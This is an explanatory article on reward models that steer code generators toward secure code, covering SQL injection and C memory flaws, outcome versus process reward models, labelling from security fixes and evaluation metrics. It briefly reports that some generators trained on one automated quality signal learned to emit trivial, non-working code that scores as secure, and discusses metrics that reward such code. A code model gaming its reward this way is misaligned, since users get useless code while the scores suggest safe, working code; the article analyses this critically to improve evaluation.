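# Reward models that guide code generators toward safer code during generation: design choices, costs and evidence

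## Background: insecure generated code and the ways to reduce it

Language models write a large share of new software, and much of their code works but contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Developers can ask the model for safer code, train it to write safer code, or check the code afterwards. They can also leave the code-writing model (the *generator*) unchanged and add a second model that scores code for security. The system then uses extra computation on each request to find a program with a high score. In some designs, scoring begins before the program is complete.

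### A program that works and is exploitable

MITRE, a non-profit organisation in the United States, keeps a catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Entry CWE-89 is SQL injection: text from a stranger becomes part of a command to a database. A small task from Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, shows how easily this happens. A web application keeps its mailing list in a database, and the generator has to complete the page through which people unsubscribe. One possible completion is this:

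```python
@app.route('/unsubscribe')
def unsubscribe():
    email = request.args.get('email')

    db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")

    query = "DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"

    db.execute(query)
    db.commit()
    return "You are unsubscribed."
```

The function reads an email address from the web request, opens the database, builds a command by joining three strings, and runs it. For the address `alice@example.com`, it correctly builds `DELETE FROM users WHERE email = 'alice@example.com'`. The function passes its functional test, which creates a small database, calls the function and checks that the address is gone.

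Now suppose a visitor submits `' OR '1'='1` in place of an address. The joined string becomes `DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is true of every row, so the database deletes every subscriber. The repair takes two lines:

```python
    query = "DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?"

    db.execute(query, (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database library passes the address separately, as data, so a quotation mark inside it is treated as part of the address. Both versions pass the functional test because that test submits only ordinary addresses. Distinguishing them takes either a security test that submits the malicious string and checks that the other rows are still there, or a *static analyser*, a tool such as CodeQL that looks for flaws without running the code.

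### How often generators write such code

The unsubscribe task originated in the first systematic study of the problem, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021). The study gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could contain a known weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. On the original version of the unsubscribe task, 8 of 12 valid completions contained the injection. The study did not check whether the programs worked, so a completion that updated a record when it should have deleted one could still count as non-vulnerable.

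Copilot also ranked its suggestions by confidence, but picking the top-ranked one was about as safe as picking at random. In the 54 scenarios that covered common software weaknesses, 44.0% of all valid programs were vulnerable, and the top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 44.4% of scenarios. A generator's confidence reflects how well a completion fits the surrounding code, and vulnerable code often fits well, which is a reason to get a security score from another source.

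Those figures are from 2021, and generators have changed a great deal since, but the gap between working code and safe code is still wide. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and ran six leading models on them as coding agents that could read, build and test the project before submitting their work. The instructions described only what the software should do. Depending on the model, the code passed hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on 25.1% of tasks, and the worst did so on 16.4%.

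Asking for secure code helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, three of the four models they re-ran gained between 15 and 22 percentage points on the joint test, with almost no loss of function. The fourth gained about one point. Every model still failed the joint test on more than half of the tasks.

SQL injection is one of the easier flaws for current generators to avoid, so the unsubscribe handler illustrates the mechanism but is less representative of the hard cases. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 18 models tested by the security company Veracode in October 2026 avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of tests. They avoided cross-site scripting, where a stranger's text ends up as executable code in a web page, in 18%.

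### How a generator samples, and how a reward model scores

A generator does not map each request to one fixed program. Given the request $x$ and the code so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. A sampling routine draws one token, appends it and repeats the cycle until the program ends. The probability of a whole program $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ is the product over all the draws:

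$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The code so far is the *prefix*. In the unsubscribe handler, security depends mostly on a single token draw. When the prefix ends in `WHERE email = `, the next token may be the single quotation mark that leads into string joining or the question mark of the placeholder. If the generator gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35, the same request yields a vulnerable program on most runs and a safe one on about a third of them. Copilot's twelve completions, eight vulnerable and four not, are consistent with this pattern.

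Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, often 0.95, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from that set. This removes many useless tokens, but it can also remove safe code. If the question mark falls outside the set at that point, repeated runs will never produce it there.

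A *reward model*, which some writers call a *verifier*, takes a request and some code and returns a score that is meant to be higher for better code. It is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top. For security, the score is a prediction learned from examples of vulnerable and safe code. The reward model does not run or attack the program, and it can score vulnerable code too high or safe code too low.

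Reward models differ in when they give a score. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished program, so the unsubscribe handler gets one score, after its last line. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each *step*, which might be a block of code ending in a blank line. The handler above has four such blocks, so it would get four scores, each based on everything written up to that point. A good PRM would give the first two blocks high scores and the third a lower one, because the third puts the address into the query string. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of this kind for security. A low score from a PRM arrives early enough to act on and is tied to a specific place in the code.

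### Acting on each request, or on the weights

A security signal can act during training or at inference time. During training, it changes the generator's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its token probabilities. At *inference time*, when the generator is answering a request, the weights stay fixed and the signal affects only the code produced for that request. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, groups the techniques that leave the weights fixed by when they act: before generation, during decoding (the drawing of tokens), or in a loop after generation. Training techniques form a fourth group. The review also compares techniques at equal numbers of model calls.

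Training the generator takes a lot of computation once, and afterwards each request needs only a single program from it. Training also requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model normally lack. Inference-time methods work with a fixed generator and can switch to a better reward model as soon as one is available, but they need extra computation for every request. Using more computation per request to get a better output is called *inference-time scaling*. With a reward model, it takes three main forms.

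*Best-of-n* generates n complete programs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't need to score unfinished code, so an outcome reward model is enough.

*Step-level search* samples several versions of the next step, scores each extended prefix and continues only from the best. It can therefore discard a vulnerable query block before the generator writes the rest of the handler.

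*Token-level guidance* uses a score from another model to raise the probability of some next tokens and lower that of others while a program is being generated. In the handler, it could make the question mark more likely than the quotation mark without comparing complete programs.

The main alternative on the training side is *reinforcement learning on full rollouts*, where a *rollout* is one complete program sampled from the generator. For each training task the generator produces several rollouts, a reward function $R$ scores each one (with a static analyser, with security tests or with a reward model), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)]$. In the simplest version, it makes every token of an above-average rollout more probable and every token of a below-average one less probable. Because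 the reward is a single number for the entire program, a bad score for the unsubscribe handler penalises the harmless line that opens the database as much as the line that builds the query. The difference between the two lines emerges only over many rollouts. Yu and colleagues argue that this method takes more and more computation as programs grow from single functions to whole repositories, because the generator must complete a program before the algorithm can update the weights. Kadam also found in the published studies that some generators trained on a single automated quality signal learned to emit trivial code.

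### Measuring security without rewarding useless code

Trivial code is a problem for measurement as well as for training, because a program that does nothing has nothing to exploit. Wu and colleagues point out that code that implements nothing passes all their security tests. For example, an unsubscribe handler that reads the address and then contains only comments would parse and satisfy a static analyser, but it would not remove the address from the mailing list.

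Whether such a program counts as a success depends on the measure. The *security rate*, SR@k, is the share of secure programs among the valid ones, with k programs kept per task. "Valid" means that the program parses or compiles; whether it does what the user asked plays no part. The measure *func@1* is the share of tasks whose one chosen program passes the functional tests, and *func-sec@1* is the share whose one chosen program passes the functional and the security tests. Take ten tasks with one program each, from a generator before and after some change meant to improve security:

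| Programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 4 | 3 |
| Works, vulnerable | 4 | 0 |
| Valid but does not work, nothing to exploit | 1 | 6 |
| Does not parse | 1 | 1 |
| **SR@1** | 5 of 9 (56%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| **func@1** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| **func-sec@1** | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The change replaced all four vulnerable programs and one good one with code that does nothing. SR@1 rose to a perfect score, while the number of usable programs fell from eight to three. Only func-sec@1 reflects the drop in programs that are both safe and useful.

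Fu and colleagues found a real case of this when they re-examined CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter generator to which earlier researchers had added a small trained component for security. The addition raised the security rate by about 18 points, to 71.9%. But it raised the joint measure, equivalent to func-sec@1, by only about three points, to 29.1%, and lowered the share of programs that worked by nearly seven points. The version of the security rate they examined also discards duplicates before counting, so a generator that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once scores 50%, although only one in ten of its programs is secure.

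Yu and colleagues treat SR@k and safe@k as two names for the same measure, but by their own descriptions only safe@k requires the code to work.

Some studies report the *functionality-security gap*, which is the difference between func@1 and func-sec@1. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 32 models on 119 short tasks. Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's func@1 was 0.94, so its func-sec@1 was about 0.66. Each task asks for a single function, which is much easier than the larger projects of Wu and colleagues. The gap can also mislead on its own. In the toy example, it shrinks from 0.4 to zero only because the insecure programs stopped working, so it is meaningful only alongside func@1 and func-sec@1.

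Both measures extend to more than one attempt. If a generator writes $n$ programs for a task and $b$ of them are functional and secure, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one good program is

$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and func-sec@k is the average of this over all tasks. Take Copilot's twelve completions of the unsubscribe task, and assume that the four safe ones also worked. For $k=1$ the value is $4/12$, or 0.33. For $k=3$ it is $1 - 56/220$, or about 0.75.

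This number is the ceiling for best-of-n, an inference-time method. A reward model that always recognised the good program would reach it, and one that chose at random would stay at 0.33. The ceiling can be well above what a single attempt achieves. In the results of Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced working and secure code on 198 of the 450 tasks, against 113 for the best agent alone. None of the six did on the other 252 tasks, so even a perfect reward model could not have selected a working and secure program for them.

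## What a security score on unfinished code can mean

Suppose a generator has written the first two blocks of the unsubscribe handler, which read an address and open the database, and a process reward model scores this prefix 0.4 out of 1. The score is wrong if it is meant to rate the code so far, because both blocks are harmless. It is about right if it is meant to predict whether the finished handler will be secure, and the generator goes on to write the safe placeholder in roughly a third of its runs. If the score is only used to rank this prefix against other candidates, 0.4 has no meaning by itself.

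All these kinds of models are called process reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term for models that predict whether each step is correct, and others for models that predict how likely the whole solution is to succeed. The choice of what to predict affects which prefixes a search keeps and whether one reward model can serve several generators.

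### Flaws, value and progress

A *flaw score* estimates whether the prefix already contains a vulnerability. The correct score depends on the code and on what counts as a flaw, so the same prefix should get the same score whichever generator wrote it.

A *value score* is an estimate of how likely the finished program is to be secure when a particular generator $G$ continues from the prefix $p$. Let $\text{secure}(y)$ be 1 if a finished program $y$ is secure and 0 if it is vulnerable. Then

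$$V_G(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{secure}(y) \mid p, G\big] = \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } p} P_G(y \mid p)\,\text{secure}(y)$$

The sum covers every way of finishing the program, each weighted by the probability that $G$ finishes it that way. The same prefix can therefore have different values under different generators. Like the security rate, the formula rewards code that does nothing, unless $\text{secure}(y)$ also requires the program to work.

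A *progress score* is an estimate of how much one step changed the value. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards should measure this quantity, which reinforcement learning calls the *advantage*. For a step $s$ added to a prefix $p$, it is

$$A_G(p, s) = V_G(p + s) - V_G(p)$$

If all the candidate steps extend the same prefix, the subtracted term is the same for each, so value and progress rank them the same way. The rankings can differ when a search compares steps from different prefixes. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from another prefix raises it by 0.20. If the harmful step lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 and the helpful one raises it from 0.40 to 0.60, a search that ranks by value and can keep only one prefix keeps the harmful step. That may still be the better choice,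 since 0.75 is more than 0.60, but a search that always chooses this way never explores the prefix that is improving. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to the value and rank by the sum.

Yu and colleagues also use the word "advantage", which they define as a step's score minus the batch average. Their model, SecCodePRM, learns mainly from the lines that a security fix changed, so this advantage compares flaw scores between candidates and does not measure a change in value.

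### Four hard cases

Programs often read untrusted input long before they clean it. A handler that serves files might take a file name from the request, join it to a folder path in the next block, and only then check that the result is still inside the folder. After the second block, the code has no flaw because it has not opened a file. The value of the unfinished code at that point depends on how often the generator goes on to write the check.

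*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives one precise definition of "flaw". Its detector looks for a path from a *source*, where outside data enters the program, to a *sink*, where the program uses data in a dangerous way, without a *sanitizer* in between to clean the data. The file handler has a source but no sink yet, so it passes. The detector counts building a query without placeholders as a sink, so it would flag the unsubscribe handler at its third block. But the generator could still add a check that rejects any address containing a quotation mark before the query runs. Under a stricter definition, the detector would not flag the handler until it calls `db.execute`. So even a flaw score depends on how one decides when a risky construction becomes a vulnerability.

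In C, a program can free a piece of memory and then use it later, which may let an attacker control the data that the program reads there. Freeing memory is normal, so a prefix that ends with the `free` call is clean, but its value is lower if the generator tends to use the same memory again. Training labels can blur the difference between a flaw that is already present and one that is likely to follow. If a fix moves the `free` call below the last use, a comparison of the two versions marks the `free` line as flawed, although nothing was wrong when the prefix ended there. A model trained on this label partly learns to predict whether later code will introduce a flaw.

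Copying `n` bytes into a buffer is dangerous if the program never compared `n` with the buffer's size. Before the generator writes the copy, the missing check is not a flaw, because the generator may still add it. A flaw score should therefore fall only at the copy, whereas a value score can fall earlier, when the generator passes the point where it would normally have written the check. The diffusion detector also looks for dangerous calls that lack a required guard. It can do so early because a diffusion model fills in the program out of order, so the call may be there while the space for its guard is still blank. Most generators write from left to right, so they have no blank space left above the call.

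The hardest case is a helper function whose safety depends on its callers:

```python
def delete_users(db, condition):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE " + condition)
```

This code is safe if every caller passes fixed text and vulnerable if one of them passes a visitor's input. If the generator has yet to write the callers, the value is still well defined as an average over the callers it would write, but whether the code has a flaw is not yet settled. If the callers are in a file that the reward model does not receive, the model lacks the information needed for either score. *SymLift* (2026), which studies vulnerability detection in code fragments, notes that a fragment can be valid and even compile without the outside code needed to analyse it.

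Yu and colleagues describe a real bug that has the same structure inside one function. A password-change service checks incoming packets and, when one is malformed, jumps to an error handler further down. In the vulnerable version, the handler sends an error message to a return address that an attacker may have forged. The fix redirects four of the jumps so that the service drops the packet without replying. SecCodePRM identified the vulnerability, which the baseline methods missed. In a prefix that ends at one of the jumps, however, the handler does not exist yet and the generator could still write one that sends nothing, so a low score at that point would have to be a forecast of the code to come.

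### How the two rankings can reverse

If "flaw" meant damage that no later code could repair, a flawed prefix would have a value of zero and could never outrank a clean one. Most working definitions are looser than that, and then the rankings can reverse. Take two ways of starting a C function that copies a user's name into a 32-byte buffer:

```c
/* Prefix A */
char name[32];
strncpy(name, input, sizeof name);

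/* Prefix B */
char name[32];
size_t n = strlen(input);
```

In prefix A, `strncpy` copies at most 32 bytes, but it leaves out the zero byte that marks the end of a string if the input is 32 bytes or longer. Later code could then read past the end of the buffer. This is a recognised weakness, CWE-170, and programmers usually fix it with one more line that sets the last byte to zero. Prefix B only measures the input, so it contains no flaw.

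Suppose generator $G$ was trained on many examples of the `strncpy` idiom and, from prefix A, adds the terminating line with probability 0.9. From prefix B, it checks the length before copying with probability 0.4. If it takes the precaution the prefix needs, the rest of the program is secure with probability 0.9; otherwise the program is vulnerable. Under $G$, the value of A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the value of B is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A second generator, $H$, adds the terminating line with probability 0.3 and the length check with probability 0.9.

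| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a flaw now | yes | no |
| Value with generator $G$ | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Value with generator $H$ | 0.27 | 0.81 |

B gets the better flaw score whichever generator is running. Continuing from B with $G$ would raise the risk of a vulnerable program from 0.19 to 0.64. With $H$, B is better on both the flaw score and this risk.

The flaw score is the natural choice for warning a developer about code on the screen, and Yu and colleagues compare SecCodePRM to a spell-checker in their conference summary. The value score is more relevant to steering a generator, but a value estimated from $G$ would misdirect a search that uses $H$. A developer who switches generators can keep using a good flaw score but may have to retrain the model that produces the value score.

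### How a model learns each score

Both approaches were in use by 2022. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained reward models on school maths problems. For one model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct" and the rest got "incorrect". For the other, every step in a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. In programming, the critic in *CodeRL* (2022) predicted the probability that a partial program would pass its unit tests. This probability is a value score for functional correctness.

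Copying the final result onto every step looks crude, since it gives harmless steps in a failed solution a bad label. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, showed why it works as a way to learn values. Suppose $m$ of the sampled solutions pass through the prefix $p$, with final results $y_1, \dots, y_m$ of 0 or 1. Training with squared error looks for the score $f(p)$ that minimises

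$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(f(p) - y_i\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i y_i$, the share of those solutions that succeeded. This share estimates $V_G(p)$ without labels for individual steps.

When Yu and colleagues have no line-by-line fix for a vulnerable function in SecCodePRM's training data, they start by giving every step the label of the whole function. By the argument above, such labels push the model towards a value score, in this case one that depends on how whoever wrote the training code, usually human programmers, would continue. Its scores can therefore mix judgements about flaws with forecasts of what a typical programmer would write next.

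A more direct way to estimate a value is a *Monte Carlo estimate*: stopping at a prefix, letting a generator finish the program many times and counting the successes. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used eight completions per step and defined two labels. The *soft* label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The *hard* label is 1 if at least one completion does. For security, a security test or a static analyser would check each completion. The unsubscribe handler has three unfinished prefixes, so labelling them with eight completions each means generating and checking 24 more programs.

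Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, brought hard labels to code. They call a prefix correct if some continuation passes all the unit tests, and they approximate this with 20 completions. To test fewer prefixes, they use a binary search that starts in the middle of the program and moves later if a completion passes and earlier if none does. The search works because if a long prefix can become a correct program, so can every shorter prefix of it. Soft labels lack this property, because their value can rise again after a bad step.

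Hard labels can label a dangerous prefix "good", because one secure completion is enough. If the generator writes a vulnerable program from a prefix nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight completions is secure is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. With 20 completions, it is 88%. Soft labels avoid this problem but are noisy. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that a model should learn from the count itself, such as four successes in eight, because training on the ratio treats a rough estimate as exact.

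A more basic dispute is whether Monte Carlo labels measure the correctness of a step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human judgements of individual maths steps. The labels matched the human judgements on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model that wrote the completions. Some wrong steps got good labels because the model later corrected itself, and some correct steps got bad labels because it later made a mistake. *GenPRM* (2025) also reports correct steps getting bad labels on hard questions, where the completing model often fails even from a correct step.

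In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on labels from different sources and tested it in two ways. The model first had to find the first wrong step in a solution, measured by an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. It also had to choose the best of eight finished solutions.

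| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels were clearly the worst for locating errors and slightly the best for choosing a solution. The differences in the last column are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the labels train a model to predict value. Xie and colleagues treat the labels' dependence on the generator as noise, which is reasonable if the goal is to find mistakes. But a score used to steer one fixed generator should reflect that generator's tendencies. The distinction between finding mistakes and predicting outcomes is also less sharp in practice. Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on final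 answers agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels, though they caution that this may be specific to their set of problems.

### The argument for scoring early

The case for scoring code before it is finished rests on three premises:

1. Flaws show early, well before the end of the program.
2. A model can recognise them from the prefix alone.
3. When it does, the generator has a safer continuation available.

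To support the claim that flaws show early, Yu and colleagues examined code with known vulnerabilities and found that about the first 40% to 60% of tokens covered all the vulnerable code, including the functions that call it. In their interpretation, an expert reading the code notices a warning sign, such as unsanitised input, at around 40% and confirms it at around 60%, on seeing the dangerous use of that input.

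The measurement suggests only that a typical flaw is complete while a good part of the program is still missing. It gives the position of vulnerable lines whose location was already known. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to human experts but describe no experiment in which experts read partial programs, so there is no record of how many flaws experts would have caught or how often they would have raised a false alarm. The sample consists of vulnerable code, and secure programs may contain the same warning signs at the 40% mark and deal with them later, as the file handler does. The 60% mark is also not especially early, because a single flawed line would lie at the halfway point on average if flaws were spread evenly through programs. A search that abandons a program at the 60% mark saves at most 40% of that program's tokens.

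There is better evidence that models can recognise flaws in incomplete code, though they make many mistakes. In *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) built a detector for code that a developer is still typing. Their opening example is a database query with an injection flaw, which they want to flag at the end of the query line, before the statement is complete. They collected flaws that CodeQL had found in public projects and split each piece of code at a random point before the flaw. The model received both parts, so it learned to recognise a flaw already present rather than predict one. Their preferred version had a precision of 59% and a recall of 63%, so about four in ten warnings were false and it missed more than a third of the flaws. SecCodePRM scores code step by step, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall,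 varies widely between datasets.

Whether a safer continuation is available depends on the generator and on the prefix. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues with ten finished programs per task, a perfect selector would have reached a security rate of 92%, so at least one of the ten was usually secure. Because those programs were sampled from the start, the result does not show how often a program can still be finished securely after the generator has made a bad choice. The security rate also does not measure whether the code works. For more than half of Wu and colleagues' harder tasks, none of six agents produced a solution that was both working and secure.

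The timing of the warning also matters. Suppose a search scores each step for flaws and keeps the best candidate. It will accept the step that frees the memory, because that step contains no flaw. If the generator then almost always uses the memory again, every candidate for the next step may be vulnerable, and the search has to go back to find a safe one. A good value score would have fallen at the `free` call, while the search could still choose a different step.

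Even if all three premises hold, scoring early has to beat the simpler method of finishing several programs and choosing one. Results from mathematics are mixed. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, selecting after every step raised the rate of wrong final answers by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with selecting among full solutions. Setlur and colleagues included progress in their step scores and found that step-level search was more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model, for the same amount of computation. Scoring errors matter more at early steps, because a wrong score there removes every solution that would have followed instead of affecting a single finished candidate.

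## Building a security reward model: steps, labels and accuracy

Public vulnerability collections pair flawed functions with their fixes, but they rarely show where in the code each flaw begins, which a process reward model has to learn. For SecCodePRM, Yu and colleagues locate that point by comparing each flawed function with its fixed version. Their model is built on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code generator with 7 billion parameters, and its small final layer classifies each step as secure or vulnerable.

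### Where a step ends

Yu and colleagues split each training program at its blank lines and discard blocks that contain only comments or white space. Some splits separate code that belongs together, so the researchers then merge some blocks based on their syntax. They attach a block such as `return 0;` or `break;` to the block before it, and a bare variable declaration to the block after it. Before merging, the blocks in their test data average roughly 60 to 90 tokens.

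Two blocks merge only if they have the same label. In the training data, `return 0;` therefore stays a separate step only when its label differs from the previous block's. As a result, the way a program is divided reveals something about its labels. Newly generated code has no labels, so SecCodePRM scores it at every blank line. The tests on unfinished code use steps from the training pipeline, which may make them a little easier than real use.

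Blank lines are also a matter of style, and if a generator wrote the unsubscribe handler without any, SecCodePRM would give it a single score at the end. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses whole functions as steps, though its reward model scores correctness rather than security. The method prompts the generator to put each operation into its own function, with the main function first and a short description at the top of each. Dai and colleagues give feedback on every line, which can produce hundreds of steps for one program.

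The measured benefit of function-sized steps is small. When FunPRM was used to choose one of eight programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini, the chosen programs solved 80.9% of 131 programming problems. A version without the division into functions, which in effect scores only finished programs, reached 80.1%, a difference of about one problem. On 454 problems with four weaker generators, FunPRM beat a separately built outcome reward model by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points, but the two models also differed in other ways.

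For security, the order of the functions could matter more than their size. The safety of a helper such as `delete_users` depends on its callers. If the main function comes first, the reward model's input already includes some of those calls when the model scores the helper.

### Labels from security fixes

To label the steps, Yu and colleagues align the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function and treat any text the two don't share as the difference. Each step $s_t$ of the vulnerable version gets a label $y_t$, which is 0 (vulnerable) if the step contains any part of the difference and 1 (secure) otherwise. Every step of the fixed version gets a 1. In the unsubscribe handler, the fix changes the line that builds the query and the line that runs it, so the first two blocks count as secure and the last two as vulnerable, including the harmless lines that commit the change and return a message.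 If the fix had also renamed a variable in the first block, that block would count as vulnerable too.

The rule has more trouble with a fix that only adds a missing check. This C code copies a packet into a buffer without comparing their sizes:

```c
size_t n = packet->length;

memcpy(buffer, packet->data, n);
```

The fix puts a check between the two blocks:

```c
size_t n = packet->length;

if (n > sizeof buffer)
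    return -1;

memcpy(buffer, packet->data, n);
```

Both original blocks reappear unchanged, so neither overlaps with the difference. Taken literally, the rule labels the whole vulnerable version secure, which teaches the model that an unchecked copy is safe. If the programmer had left no blank line between the check and the copy, the second block of the fixed version would contain both. A comparison of whole blocks would then treat the copying block as changed and label it vulnerable, but a comparison of single lines would still find no change to the original lines. The label can therefore depend on a blank line and on whether the alignment compares blocks or lines, which Yu and colleagues do not specify. Their fallback of giving every step the whole function's label also covers ambiguous alignments, but it is unclear whether it applies here.

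Such fixes are probably common. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes most security fixes as additive and mentions inserted `if` statements as an example, but gives no count. Consistent with this, the average function in the PrimeVul pairs in SecCodePRM's training data grows from 1,491 to 1,528 tokens when fixed. Many of those additions will fall inside an existing block, where comparing whole blocks would catch them. The share that leaves a vulnerable function without any vulnerable step is unknown.

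Yu and colleagues apply a second rule that also labels as vulnerable the steps of every function that calls the flawed function, directly or through other functions. This rule would mark a caller of `delete_users` as vulnerable even if the caller passes only fixed text. If a caller appears above the flawed function in the file, the rule also trains the model to predict a flaw in code that has not been written yet.

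Labels from sampled completions avoid the dependence on fixes but are noisy, as the comparisons with human judgements in mathematics showed. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise in FunPRM's labels with the one kind of label they trust, the unit-test result of a finished program. They keep a table $\theta$ with one adjustable correction for each sampled label $\hat r$. In each round, the reward model $f$ first moves its weights $\phi$ one small step towards the corrected labels:

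$$\phi' = \phi - \eta \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(\text{prefixes}),\ \hat r + \theta\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the prediction error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The corrections then change in the direction that makes the updated model better at predicting test results:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\phi'}(\text{finished programs}),\ \text{test results}\big)$$

The method adjusts any label that made the model worse at judging finished programs. It would also work for security if every finished program came with a reliable security test. In FunPRM, the version without corrections solved 80.2% of the 131 problems, again about one fewer than the full version.

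### A shortcut in the training data

A model can do well on a dataset without learning anything about security if the vulnerable functions are much longer than the secure ones. In the training part of BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ code, vulnerable functions average 720 tokens and secure ones 256. In the unpaired part of PrimeVul, another such collection, the averages are 1,508 and 342. A model could do fairly well on both by labelling every long function vulnerable. Yu and colleagues call this "token length hacking" and dropped both datasets from training. They describe the vulnerable examples as up to three times longer, but their figures for PrimeVul give a ratio of more than four.

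Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions largely remove the shortcut because the two versions are almost the same length. The remaining training data includes 7,305 pairs from PrimeVul, 720 from SVEN, a small human-labelled collection, and 19,579 from PreciseBugs, which contains much longer programs in several languages. ReposVul, a collection of C and C++ code from whole repositories, adds 785 vulnerable and 11,830 secure examples. According to this inventory, none of the data is in JavaScript. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how well the model generalises to other languages or to new kinds of vulnerability.

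### From labels to a score

Vulnerable steps are rare even in these pairs. In PrimeVul's training pairs they make up 6.9% of all steps, so a model could get a low training loss by calling almost everything secure. Yu and colleagues therefore give mistakes on vulnerable steps more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{y_t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The published formula has the weight inside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant and not affect training. This is presumably a misprint.

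The weight also changes what the output means. Consider all steps whose true chance of being vulnerable is $q$, and let $w$ be the weight of a vulnerable step relative to a secure one. The loss is smallest when the model's output for them is

$$p(\text{vulnerable}) = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

Giving flawed steps a weight of 13.5 would make the two classes count equally in the PrimeVul pairs. A step with the average risk of 6.9% would then get an output of 0.5, so that output would indicate average risk rather than a 50% chance of a flaw.

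The score of a step is the margin between the two outputs:

$$r_t = p(\text{secure}) - p(\text{vulnerable})$$

The score is the probability that the code is secure minus the probability that it is insecure. Because the two probabilities add up to one, the score equals $2\,p(\text{secure}) - 1$ and runs from −1 to 1. A sharp fall in the score from one step to the next is supposed to mark where a flaw enters the program.

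To judge a whole program, Yu and colleagues average its step scores with weights proportional to $e^{-r_i/\tau}$, so low scores count for more. If the four blocks of the unsubscribe handler score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, their plain average is 0.18, but their weighted average with $\tau = 0.5$ is −0.43. In a long file, many high-scoring blocks can still outweigh the low scores. If the file also contained 111 other blocks, each scoring 0.9, the weighted average would rise to 0.57. A smaller $\tau$ would give the two low-scoring blocks more weight.

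A reward model that only has to choose among programs for the same request doesn't need a meaningful zero point. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, take advantage of this in CodeScaler, which judges the correctness of complete programs without running them. Each training pair consists of a program $c^+$ that passed all its tests and a program $c^-$ that failed at least one. The model learns scores $r$ for which

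$$P(c^+ \text{ is better than } c^-) = \sigma\big(r(c^+) - r(c^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. A vulnerable function and its fix would form such a pair as well, although this kind of training gives one score per program and none for individual steps.

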